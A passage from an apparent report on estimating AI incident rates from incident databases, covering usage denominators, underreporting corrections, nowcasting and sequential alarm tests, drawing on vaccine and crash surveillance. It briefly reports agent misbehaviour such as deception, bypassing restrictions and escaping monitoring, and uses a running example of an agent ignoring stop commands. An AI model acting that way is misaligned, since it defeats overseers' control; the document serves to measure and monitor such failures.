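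From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the database had 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Over four years that is a drop of about 1.1, which is large relative to the average of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear by chance 27% of the time if the true rate had not changed. By a rough calculation from that p-value, the data are also compatible with a rise of almost 0.9 over the four years. The study suggests that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents, which may well be right, but this result is too weak to establish it.

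The rate also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California, and one of those incidents concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. A company that expanded into Texas could raise the calculated rate without driving any differently. Lin and colleagues add that California has applied different reporting requirements to testing and commercial deployment, so miles may no longer be counted once a company starts carrying paying passengers.

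In a national comparison, Mengesha and colleagues found a clearer fall in the crash rate. Federal records contained 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

This fall is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's published totals according to its share of the market. They averaged two figures for that share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Using one or the other would put the 2025 rate anywhere from 4.4 to 7.5. The federal reporting threshold also rose in June 2025, which removed some minor crashes from the count. At the central mileage estimate, the new threshold would have had to exclude about 740 crashes in half a year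 to account for the whole fall, which is hard to believe. At the lowest mileage estimate, 270 would be enough.

### Deepfakes and software popularity

Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so for its second case *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses a stand-in, the stars that users give to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper adds up the stars of eight popular face-swapping and voice-cloning projects and halves the weight of each star every 24 months, to allow for tools falling out of use.

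The study covered 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. A statistical model predicted each month's incidents from the stars, the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend. The study measured excess risk as the gap between the actual and predicted figures. An algorithm for detecting lasting shifts found one in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Excess risk then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for 43 months. The database gained 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before the shift and 6.5 a month afterwards.

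Stars can replace use in this calculation only if the two grow at the same pace. Suppose people make ten times as many deepfakes, each as likely as before to cause an incident, while stars only double. Incidents rise tenfold, and the calculation wrongly shows a fivefold increase in risk. Commercial products make such a gap likely. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, and none of those images would have added a star to any of the eight projects.

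The date of the break is also uncertain. In one check, the main break fell in September 2021 when the half-life of a star was the original 24 months, but in February 2022 when it was shortened to six or 12 months. A more sensitive setting of the algorithm divided the period into five parts, and excess risk rose clearly above average only in January 2023. The study links the March 2022 break to the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its appendix attributes a surge in 2023 to Roop.

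The results for 2025 are the best reason for doubt. From February to September, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the period. Yet excess risk in the five-part version was close to its long-run average, because the number of stars had multiplied. The six-phase rules would classify those months as "rare and mitigated". The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether risk had returned to normal or the denominator had grown faster than the number of incidents.

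They also tested whether 22 policies and other interventions had changed the level of risk. A TikTok policy update in August 2020 appeared to reduce it sharply (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). But the test compared the three months before the update with the three months after, and the database was then gaining about one deepfake incident every three or four months. With so few incidents, most of the apparent effect must come from the stars, the search data and the model.

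The raw counts already show that deepfake incidents became far more common in the database. The stars don't establish the month of the change or show that each use became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the public health study, were more cautious about a narrower question, the trend in risk from deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but no source showed how many people had encountered the deepfake scams, so they called the trend "unclassifiable". That seems the better answer when the denominator is this uncertain.

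The public health study concludes that statistical methods alone are insufficient for analysing incident databases, and that its framework should structure expert judgement rather than replace it. It gives strong evidence that the statistics fall short, but only weak evidence that experts do better. The researchers set aside incidents outside California and those involving Teslas, read the remaining reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. The nearest breaks in the collision data came six months before the second turning point and two months before the third. No independent panel tried the same exercise without knowing what had happened to the industry. The researchers also acknowledge that their turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safely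 each one drove.

### Who holds the figures for chatbots and agents

For a chatbot or agent that runs on a developer's servers, the developer usually has the most complete record of use. Lin and colleagues note that the organisation best placed to calculate a failure rate also has an interest in the result, but excluding it would leave evaluators without the data. They cite an analysis of 7.14 million Waymo miles that compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers, a comparison nobody could have made from public crash records alone. They recommend that operators disclose their definitions and methods, and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can.

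A business that builds a product on someone else's model may know more than the developer about what its customers were trying to do. There may be no central record of use for open-weight models run on private computers. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer, so some incidents can't be matched to any usage figure.

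Catalogues of agent failures also lack a denominator. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its records sample public disclosures, not agent runs, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. It also counts a malware campaign as one record, however many victims it had.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, tried to get round the problem by building one index of AI usage and another of incidents. Usage rose substantially faster than incidents, even when the researchers varied their assumptions. But the incident index mixes actual harm with thwarted misuse and lawsuits, and the usage index is based mostly on consumer products. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether business agents are becoming safer.

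Mengesha and colleagues attempted a more specific estimate for chatbots. They combined ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users who live in the United States, and assumed that 0.15% of weekly users on every platform had conversations about suicide or self-harm. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while the number of conversations tripled, which suggests that the average conversation became safer.

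Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed share of bad ones, so dividing by conversations returns that share. That share came from OpenAI's tests of its own models on "challenging" conversations. OpenAI had warned that it chose those test cases because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and that the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. The totals in the millions are therefore probably much too high. The improvement may be real, but the evidence for it comes from OpenAI's testing, not from incident reports or usage data.

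### The rates that developers publish

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), one of the few developer publications to give rates from real use. It gives two denominators for each kind of conversation.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
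| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The last two rows have the same user figure but different message figures. Different definitions may explain part of this, since the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and the user figure includes only explicit ones.

Gizmodo calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users was about 560,000 people a week, and that 0.01% of its roughly 18 billion weekly messages was 1.8 million. If the detector wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, those errors alone would produce about 1.8 million flags a week. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, that its estimates may change substantially, and that later measurements may not be comparable.

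These rates measure users' distress, but they could serve as a denominator for ChatGPT's failures, since it could respond badly in any of these conversations. OpenAI reported that undesired responses had fallen by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not report the starting rate. The drop could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad responses.

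The October 2025 shares appear to be the latest that OpenAI has published for all users. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion, but the benchmark it describes tests models on realistic conversations and doesn't measure how common such conversations are. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. Multiplying the old 0.15% by a billion users would give 1.5 million people a week, but that assumes the share stayed the same while the number and habits of users changed.

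OpenAI has also released rates for agents it uses internally. AINews reports that the most common kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and bypassing restrictions, each affected less than 1% of traffic, and that less than 0.1% of agent activity escaped monitoring. "Less than 1%" is hard to use because in a million runs it could mean 9,000 cases or nine, and an analyst could not see a hundredfold increase within that range. It is also unclear whether "traffic" means runs, messages or tokens. The rate of disallowed self-harm content mentioned earlier, 3.7 per 100,000 replies, is a better example of disclosure because it specifies the failure, the AI model and the unit.

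### Does any law require usage data?

None of the AI incident laws discussed earlier appears to require developers to say how much people use their systems. California's incident form has no field for usage. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, and the Code of Practice contains similar commitments for the most powerful general-purpose models. Both call for collecting relevant data, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how to analyse it. A provider might therefore comply without calculating a failure rate.

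California's mileage rule for test vehicles is the clearest exception, and it is part of the state's road regulations, not its AI law. Federal crash reporting has no equivalent rule, and Lin and colleagues list the lack of exposure data among its limitations. Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to piece together national mileage from a trade association and Waymo's announcements.

A similar rule for AI could require frontier developers to report the number of agent runs and total running time each quarter, by product and model version. Companies may object that these figures are commercially sensitive, but a regulator could publish them in rounded form. Rounding to one significant figure, so that 14.9 million runs becomes 10 million, changes a figure by at most a factor of 1.5. In the worst case, a comparison between two quarters would be wrong by a factor of two. That would reveal a tenfold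 rise in ignored stop commands after an update, but not a 50% rise. With two significant figures, the worst error in the comparison would be about 10%.

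## Estimating what goes unreported

With a denominator, an analyst can work out how many reports arrive per run. To work out how many failures occur per run, the analyst also needs to know what share of failures became reports. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

failures = reports / (*s* × *q*)

Suppose the near-miss database receives 13 reports of ignored stop commands in a year. If half of these failures qualify and people report 5% of those, there were 520 failures. If people report only 1%, there were 2,600. Uniform underreporting cancels out of the reporting odds ratio, but it changes this estimate. An analyst cannot determine *q* from the reports alone and needs other evidence.

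### Comparison with a fuller record

The most direct method is to find a group of people in which researchers looked for every case, then count how many of those cases reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions researchers found had never reached the reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

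Those percentages imply very different corrections, even though they look close together. If 82% of cases are missing, the analyst should multiply the number of reports by 5.6. The multiplier is 17 at 94% and 50 at 98%.

Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, made a similar comparison for VAERS. Their fuller record was the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a group of healthcare organisations whose electronic records show who received a vaccine and who later fell ill. After the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the Datalink recorded 5.14 cases of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) per million doses, while VAERS received 1.31 reports per million, or about 25% of cases.

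Researchers who evaluate self-driving cars need the same kind of estimate for human drivers, who don't report every minor crash to the police. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) takes its estimate from a NHTSA report, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which combined police data with insurance records and a telephone survey.

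| Event | Estimated share reported |
|---|---|
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Under 1% |
| All drug reactions, studies in general practice | 5% |
| Serious drug reactions, studies in general practice | 20% |
| Serious drug reactions, studies in hospitals | 5% |
| Anaphylaxis after seven vaccines | 13% to 76% |
| Paralytic polio caused by the oral vaccine | 68% |
| Car crashes that only damage property | 40% |
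| Car crashes with non-fatal injuries | 68% |

People generally report severe events more often than mild ones, but the hospital figure shows that severe events can still go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites worse underreporting in Canada, where the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, that occurred over six years. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs.

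Part of the difference may come from whether people have been told to report. After the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, VAERS captured an estimated 55% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, compared with 15% among civilian men of the same age. Miller and colleagues suggest that military reporting policy may explain this. But the comparison uses only 13 reports and applies the same reference rate to both groups.

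These figures suggest that a *q* estimated from serious AI incidents shouldn't be applied to near misses. The 5% in the earlier example also looks optimistic, because a restored email is closer in severity to a rash than to paralytic polio. If people reported 1% of qualifying near misses, the mean wait for the third report would rise from 12 weeks to 60, still much shorter than the 300 weeks under the harm-only rule.

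A comparison is only as reliable as the fuller record it uses. VAERS appears to have captured 64% of Guillain-Barré cases after one vaccine against human papillomavirus, but the reference rate, from the Datalink, is based on a single case in 2.8 million doses. By the Poisson formula, one observed case is compatible with a true rate more than five times as high, which would put the share captured at about 11%. The VAERS count also included cases that began up to 200 days after vaccination, while the Datalink count included only those that began within 42 days.

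The disagreement between estimates matters even more for road crashes. Another study, which recorded volunteers' driving with cameras and sensors, estimated that drivers failed to report 84% of the damage-only crashes that qualified for a police report, not 60%. Scanlon and colleagues calculated human crash rates on ordinary streets with each correction. The rate is 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles from police records alone, 8.94 with the NHTSA correction and 19.8 with the other study's correction. A robotaxi fleet with nine crashed vehicles per million miles would look more than twice as dangerous as human drivers by the first rate, about as dangerous by the second and less than half as dangerous by the third.

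Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, which would benefit from the largest correction, but they advise caution with both and prefer to compare severe crashes, which are less likely to go unreported. Severe crashes are also rarer, so comparing them requires far more driving. For a fleet with half the human crash rate, they estimate that it takes about 1.3 million miles to demonstrate the difference using all crashes (with the larger correction), 240 million using serious injuries and 1.45 billion using deaths.

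Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, addressed the mismatch by removing the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, leaving the human figures unchanged. After merging duplicate records and excluding events such as scrapes in parking garages, they read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

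This avoids guessing how many human crashes are missing, but the judgement is subjective, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. The method would be even harder to apply to AI agents, because people haven't agreed on which agent failures a reasonable person would report.

### Overlap between two databases

When nobody has a nearly complete record of incidents, researchers can sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete ones. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, works on lists of incidents.

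Suppose one database holds 40 incidents of a certain type, another holds 30, and 12 appear in both. The first database contains 12 of the second one's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 40/0.4 = 100. In general,

total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

The two databases together hold 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 incidents, so about 42 are in neither. With only 12 matches, the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

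*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) used this approach for intussusception, a bowel obstruction that the first rotavirus vaccine could cause in infants. It linked VAERS to two studies that covered the same 19 states and seven months, matching cases on date of birth, sex, state, vaccination date and diagnosis date. It found 35 matches among 84 cases and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of the total.

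The calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. VAERS and a research study roughly meet this assumption, because the researchers looked for cases themselves rather than waiting for doctors to report them. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor don't meet it, because both draw mainly on the news.

Suppose there are 100 incidents and half of them make national news. Database A records 70% of the famous half and 10% of the obscure half, or 40 in all. Database B records 50% of the famous half and 10% of the obscure half, or 30 in all. On average they share 17.5 famous incidents and 0.5 obscure ones, so the formula estimates a total of 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67. The databases hold 52 incidents between them, so the analyst would think 15 were missing when 48 were.

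The analyst can in principle fix this by making separate estimates for famous and obscure incidents, but the obscure group would usually have no overlap, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

Other problems raise the estimate. If the analyst misses three of the original 12 matches because the records give different dates, the estimated total rises from 100 to 133. Two databases that cover different countries or languages will also overlap too little. For two news-based catalogues with careful matching, though, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

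Capture-recapture also cannot count events that had no chance of entering either database. If both databases accept only events that caused actual harm, the estimate of 100 covers only harmful incidents. In the earlier example, 1% of failures caused harm, so 100 harmful incidents would imply about 10,000 failures, and the overlap contains no information about the other 9,900. Adding a third or fourth database with the same threshold would not help.

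A better pair of lists for AI would be users' complaints and the developer's monitoring alerts, both of which can include near misses. Users and automated monitors notice different things, so the two lists are less likely to miss the same incidents. The analyst would still need run identifiers or exact times to match entries across the lists.

### Auditing logs and surveying users

An audit of randomly selected sessions doesn't depend on what people notice or newspapers cover. The auditor inspects every selected session and scales up the result to estimate the total number of failures. This is difficult for rare failures because the auditor has to inspect many sessions to find them.

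By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 3/*p* sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs at rate *p*. Measuring the rate takes many more sessions. If the audit finds *k* failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k* times the estimate, so a 20% margin requires about 96 failures.

| True failure rate | Sessions for a 95% chance of finding one | Sessions to measure the rate within 20% |
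|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 960 million |

The agent in the earlier example runs 100 million sessions a week, so the last figure equals nearly ten weeks of all its use, which is more logs than any team could read.

Auditors are much more likely to find a failure if they know where it could occur. For example, an agent can ignore a stop command only in a session where someone gives one. If users do so in one session in 10,000, which is 10,000 sessions a week, the ten weekly failures make up one in 1,000 of those sessions. A random sample of 3,000 of them would very probably include at least one failure. This method works only for failures that somebody has already thought of.

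To find failures that nobody has thought of, a developer can run a broad automated detector over every session and have people read whatever it flags. The developer then has to estimate what share of failures the detector misses, perhaps by planting 100 staged failures in the logs. If the detector finds 90 of them, the 95% interval for its success rate is 82% to 95%. That range is probably too high for new kinds of failure, because engineers tend to stage the kinds they already know about.

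An auditor can also measure *q* directly by checking which of the failures had already been reported. If users had reported five out of 100, the estimate would be 5%, with an interval from about 1.6% to 11%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 9 to 61. The correction would be quite uncertain even with 100 confirmed failures, which is a large number for a rare problem.

Surveys are cheaper and can reach people whose activity nobody logs. In a telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010, people described 2,299 crashes. After weighting the answers, the agency estimated that about 30% of crashes had not been reported to the police, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 1981. The later NHTSA estimate, based on interviews, insurance records and other sources, was that drivers did not report over half of crashes in 2019. Surveys may therefore miss many unreported crashes too, perhaps because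 people forget small ones or choose not to mention them.

When failures are very rare, people who wrongly report one distort a survey's estimate more than people who forget one. The agent's 520 failures a year might be spread across 20 million users. A survey of 10,000 users would then include, on average, 0.26 affected users. If one respondent in 1,000 misunderstood the question or misremembered, ten people would wrongly report a failure. Scaling their reports up to all users would give an estimate of more than 20,000 failures, when the actual number was 520.

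Surveys are more useful for common failures, where an interviewer can ask people whether they reported the problem and, if not, why. The answers may help explain a low *q*. In medicine, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review, which had found that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to underreporting. An estimate of *q* can therefore go out of date after a training campaign or a change of staff.

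### Reports that have not arrived yet

Some reports are missing only because they are late, so the most recent months always look safer than they were. This is a serious fault in an early warning system. Epidemiologists correct for it by *nowcasting*, which uses past delays to estimate how many reports on recent events are still to come.

Suppose 30% of reports usually arrive by the end of the month in which the event happened, 70% by the end of the next month, 90% a month later and all of them a month after that. To estimate each month's total, the analyst divides the count so far by the share of reports that should have arrived.

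| Month of the event | Reports so far | Share usually in by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months ago | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Two months ago | 36 | 90% | 40 |
| Last month | 28 | 70% | 40 |
| This month | 12 | 30% | 40 |

The raw incident count has fallen by 70%, while the corrected count has not changed. The correction matters most when few incidents are reported, but it is also least reliable then. Random variation alone makes this month's 12 reports compatible with a corrected count of about 21 to 70.

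The method fails if the delays change. If the database hires more editors and 60% of reports now arrive in the first month, an analyst who sees 24 reports and still divides by 30% will wrongly conclude that incidents have doubled. Delays calculated from recent events are also too short, because the slowest reports on those events haven't arrived. The analyst should measure delays on older events or use a method that allows for the missing reports.

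*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* shows that reporting delays vary widely. The mean was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median was one day for deepfake incidents after 2021. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can pull up a mean. If the parameters the study fitted for self-driving cars describe a log-normal curve, their median delay was about 17 days, and roughly one report in eight took more than a year. A correction based on the mean alone would badly misjudge both the early and the late reports.

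The one-day figure for deepfakes may be partly artificial, because an incident that editors could date only by its news coverage appears to have almost no delay.

Nowcasting estimates how many reports will eventually arrive, but not how many failures will never be reported, so an analyst still has to divide the corrected count by *s* × *q*. It also requires data on past reporting delays, which don't exist for a new kind of failure. The first reports of a new kind of failure may be unusually slow because people don't yet recognise what they have seen.

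### AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE database already collects reports on medical devices, including AI products. Some reports are mandatory, such as those from manufacturers, while patients and clinicians can submit voluntary ones. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* explains that possible underreporting makes it impossible to determine from MAUDE how common any type of event is.

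*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 through 2023. Its published data cover 823 devices. Many fields had missing entries, some were entirely empty, and the recorded information was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. These problems rule out some of the corrections described above, such as capture-recapture, which requires enough detail to tell whether a report and a hospital record describe the same event.

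The more basic problem is that the reports leave out the most significant risks of these devices, such as those that arise when a model's training data don't represent the patients it serves. Suppose a program that reads scans misses 10% of tumours in most patients and 15% in one ethnic group. Each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, and no doctor sees enough of them to notice the difference. The probability that anyone reports the bias itself is close to zero, and no multiplier can estimate how often a failure occurs if it produces no reports. The study therefore recommends improving MAUDE and also monitoring AI devices in ways that don't depend on reports of individual events. For example, a hospital could compare the program's readings with patients' later diagnoses.

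*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used MAUDE more cautiously. It sorted reports published up to August 2024 into 27 broad categories of device problem, then recorded only whether each problem had ever appeared for each device. This is sensible when *q* is unknown, because one credible report is enough to show that a problem can happen, even if the number of reports can't show how often it does. But a "no" may mean either that the device never failed in that way or that nobody reported it. The categories are also coarse. One covers all software problems, so it doesn't distinguish a frozen screen from a misread scan.

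### From a range of *q* to a range of failure rates

Every method leaves *q* uncertain, so an analyst should carry a range of values through the calculation instead of choosing one. For the 13 reports of ignored stop commands, suppose the analyst is confident that half of the failures qualify but can say only that *q* is between 1% and 20%. The agent runs 5.2 billion sessions a year.

| Reporting probability (*q*) | Failures in the year | Failure rate |
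|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,600 | 1 in 2 million |
| 2% | 1,300 | 1 in 4 million |
| 5% | 520 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 260 | 1 in 20 million |
| 20% | 130 | 1 in 40 million |

The number of reports is also uncertain, because a true average between about 7 and 22 a year could plausibly produce 13. Combining the lowest average with the highest *q*, and the highest average with the lowest *q*, would exaggerate the total uncertainty, since two extremes are unlikely to occur together.

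Mengesha and colleagues give each quantity a central estimate and an *uncertainty factor*, *u*. They assume a log-normal distribution in which 95% of the probability lies between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. A computer then repeatedly draws random values for all the quantities and records the spread of the results. The number of incidents already on record sets a floor for the true number. They decline to estimate any quantity whose plausible range covers more than a factor of 100.

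For the stop commands, *q* has a central value of about 4.5% and an uncertainty factor of about 4.5. Combining this uncertainty with the random variation in the count gives a range of roughly 120 to 2,900 failures. That is barely wider than the 130 to 2,600 in the table, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from *q*, and collecting reports for another year would hardly narrow the range. The audit described earlier, which put *q* between 1.6% and 11%, would reduce a twentyfold range to a sevenfold one.

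The audit is worth its cost only if it could change the developer's decision. If the developer would withdraw the agent at any failure rate above one in 100 million, every row of the table leads to withdrawal, so a better estimate of *q* is unnecessary. If the limit is one in 10 million, the range includes values on both sides of it, and the audit could change the outcome.

Trends are easier to estimate than levels, provided *q* stays the same. If reports double while use and *q* are constant, failures have doubled, whatever the value of *q*. The analyst can test that conclusion by calculating how much *q* would have to change to explain the whole rise. In this example *q* would only have to double, and the vaccine data suggest that much larger changes are possible. VAERS captured an estimated 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, when health officials were encouraging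 reports, and 13% after flu vaccines in general in later years.

Differences between the underlying studies may account for some of that nearly sixfold gap, but the gap is still larger than the 4.9-fold rise in AI misbehaviour that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X. To settle how much of that rise was real, someone would have to audit a random sample of agent runs from the beginning and end of the period, if the developers still have the logs.

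## Testing as reports arrive and checking the alarms

An early warning system has to test its reports repeatedly, because waiting for a full year of data would make the warning too late. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong, but only if the analyst runs it once. An analyst who runs it on each week's new reports for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^52). Testing all the accumulated reports each week lowers that chance, because most of the data stay the same from one week to the next, but a standard two-sided test would still raise a false alarm in about 32% of years.

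*Early stopping in clinical PET studies*, which examined repeated testing in brain-scan research, found that false positives became more common the longer testing could go on. Its suggested remedies include starting later, testing less often and demanding stronger evidence. Starting later and testing less often delay detection, so an early warning system mostly has to rely on demanding stronger evidence.

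*Sequential tests* set the required strength of evidence so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays below a chosen limit. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes MaxSPRT, a sequential test that vaccine researchers often use. Each time the analyst looks at the data, they find the increase in risk that best fits the data and calculate how much better that increase explains the data than no increase would. The test raises an alarm if the result exceeds a critical value, which the analyst sets beforehand from the planned number of looks and the data expected at each.

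These tests protect against chance but not against changes in how people record events. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the team behind the Vaccine Safety Datalink chose sequential methods for its weekly checks and tried them on vaccines with known problems. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than its replacement, contradicting earlier studies. When the team checked the raw data, it found strong trends over time in the recorded seizure rates, most likely because data collection had improved.

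### A test for overrepresented groups

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for databases of individual reports about one system. The test checks whether any group reports harm more often than its share of the system's users would suggest. The analyst must know each group's share, but not the total number of users.

The test checks whether a group's share of reports, *r*, is more than β times its share of users, *p*, where the analyst chooses β. If young men are 10% of users and β is 2, the test checks for evidence that they account for more than 20% of reports.

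The version that performed best overall works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary £1 for each group and bets against the assumption that the group's share of reports is no more than β*p*. Each new report multiplies the money by

1 + λ(*x* − β*p*)

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The stake, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst sets it before seeing the report, using the results so far. The test statistic is the natural logarithm of the money, so each report adds ln(1 + λ(*x* − β*p*)) to it.

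If the assumption is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a one in 100 chance of ever reaching £100. The analyst can therefore check after every report without raising the chance of a false alarm above the limit.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely, so the alarm level rises with the number of groups. If α is the acceptable chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its statistic reaches ln(number of groups/α). With 29 groups and α = 0.1, that level is ln(290), or 5.67, which is equivalent to turning a £1 stake into £290.

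A flagged group may simply report more readily. Dai and colleagues deal with this by splitting the ratio *r*/*p* into two factors:

*r*/*p* = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmful event divided by the average number. If the test shows that *r*/*p* is at least 1.75, and relative reporting is at most 1.25, then relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

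That conclusion depends on a limit to how far a group's reporting rate can differ from the average, and this limit cannot be worked out from the reports alone. For one nerve disorder, VAERS captured almost four times as large a share of cases among young military men as among civilians. If a group's reporting rate could differ that much from the average, an *r*/*p* of 1.75 would be no evidence of extra risk. The basic test also assumes that reports arrive independently, so a company that files 20 at once could trigger a false alarm.

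### Myocarditis in young men

Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of vaccinations from government data. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. With β = 3, it flagged the same group after 80 reports, on 5 April. So if these men had no extra risk, they would have had to report at least three times as readily as average to produce the excess.

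The order of the reports affects how quickly the betting test flags a group. When the researchers shuffled the full set 100 times, the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the trials.

The researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight. They suggest that doctors' case reports in early 2021 might have prompted someone to run the test, which is plausible, but an analyst without that prompt would have had to monitor many conditions. With 1,000 conditions and 29 groups for each, the alarm level would rise from 5.67 to 12.6. If the statistic had kept growing at the same average pace, an alarm would have taken about 135 reports. VAERS received the 135th between 20 April and 8 May, at least four weeks after the original alarm, which is still a modest delay for monitoring 1,000 times as many conditions.

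A high β can greatly increase the number of reports needed. In a second experiment, the researchers used real lending data to simulate complaints about mortgage refusals across 115 groups. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to flag its first group at β = 1.2, but more than 16,000 at β = 1.8. They therefore recommend starting with a low β and rerunning the test at higher values, which does not invalidate the result.

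### Testing model versions

Besides demographic groups, Dai and colleagues mention batches of a medicine, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a model version. Suppose a developer has two versions of an agent in use, both versions are used for coding and web browsing, and a database has received 21 reports of the agent ignoring stop commands.

| Group | Share of runs | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, coding | 50% | 6 |
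| Old version, browsing | 15% | 2 |
| New version, coding | 25% | 2 |
| New version, browsing | 10% | 11 |

With four groups and α = 0.1, £1 must grow to £40 to raise an alarm. This example sets β at 2 and, for simplicity, keeps λ at 1. For the new version in the browser, β*p* is 0.2, so each report from that group multiplies the money by 1.8 and every other report multiplies it by 0.8. After 20 reports, ten of them from the group, the analyst holds 1.8^10 × 0.8^10, or about £38. The 21st report also comes from the group and brings the total to £69, which raises an alarm. The researchers' rule starts λ at zero and adjusts it as reports arrive, so it would need nearly 30 reports if they kept arriving in about the same proportions.

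If users in this group are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a failure, the group's failure rate per run is at least 1.6 times the average. But runs may be the wrong measure of use. If people browsing with the new version gave 30% of all stop commands, its agents had more chances to disobey, and setting *p* to 30% would cancel the alarm.

The test can never flag the old version's coding agents at β = 2, because they account for half of all runs and their share of reports cannot exceed twice that. It also cannot detect a failure that is equally common in every group. It works best soon after an update, while the new version still has a small share of use. A developer could publish those shares every week without revealing its total number of runs.

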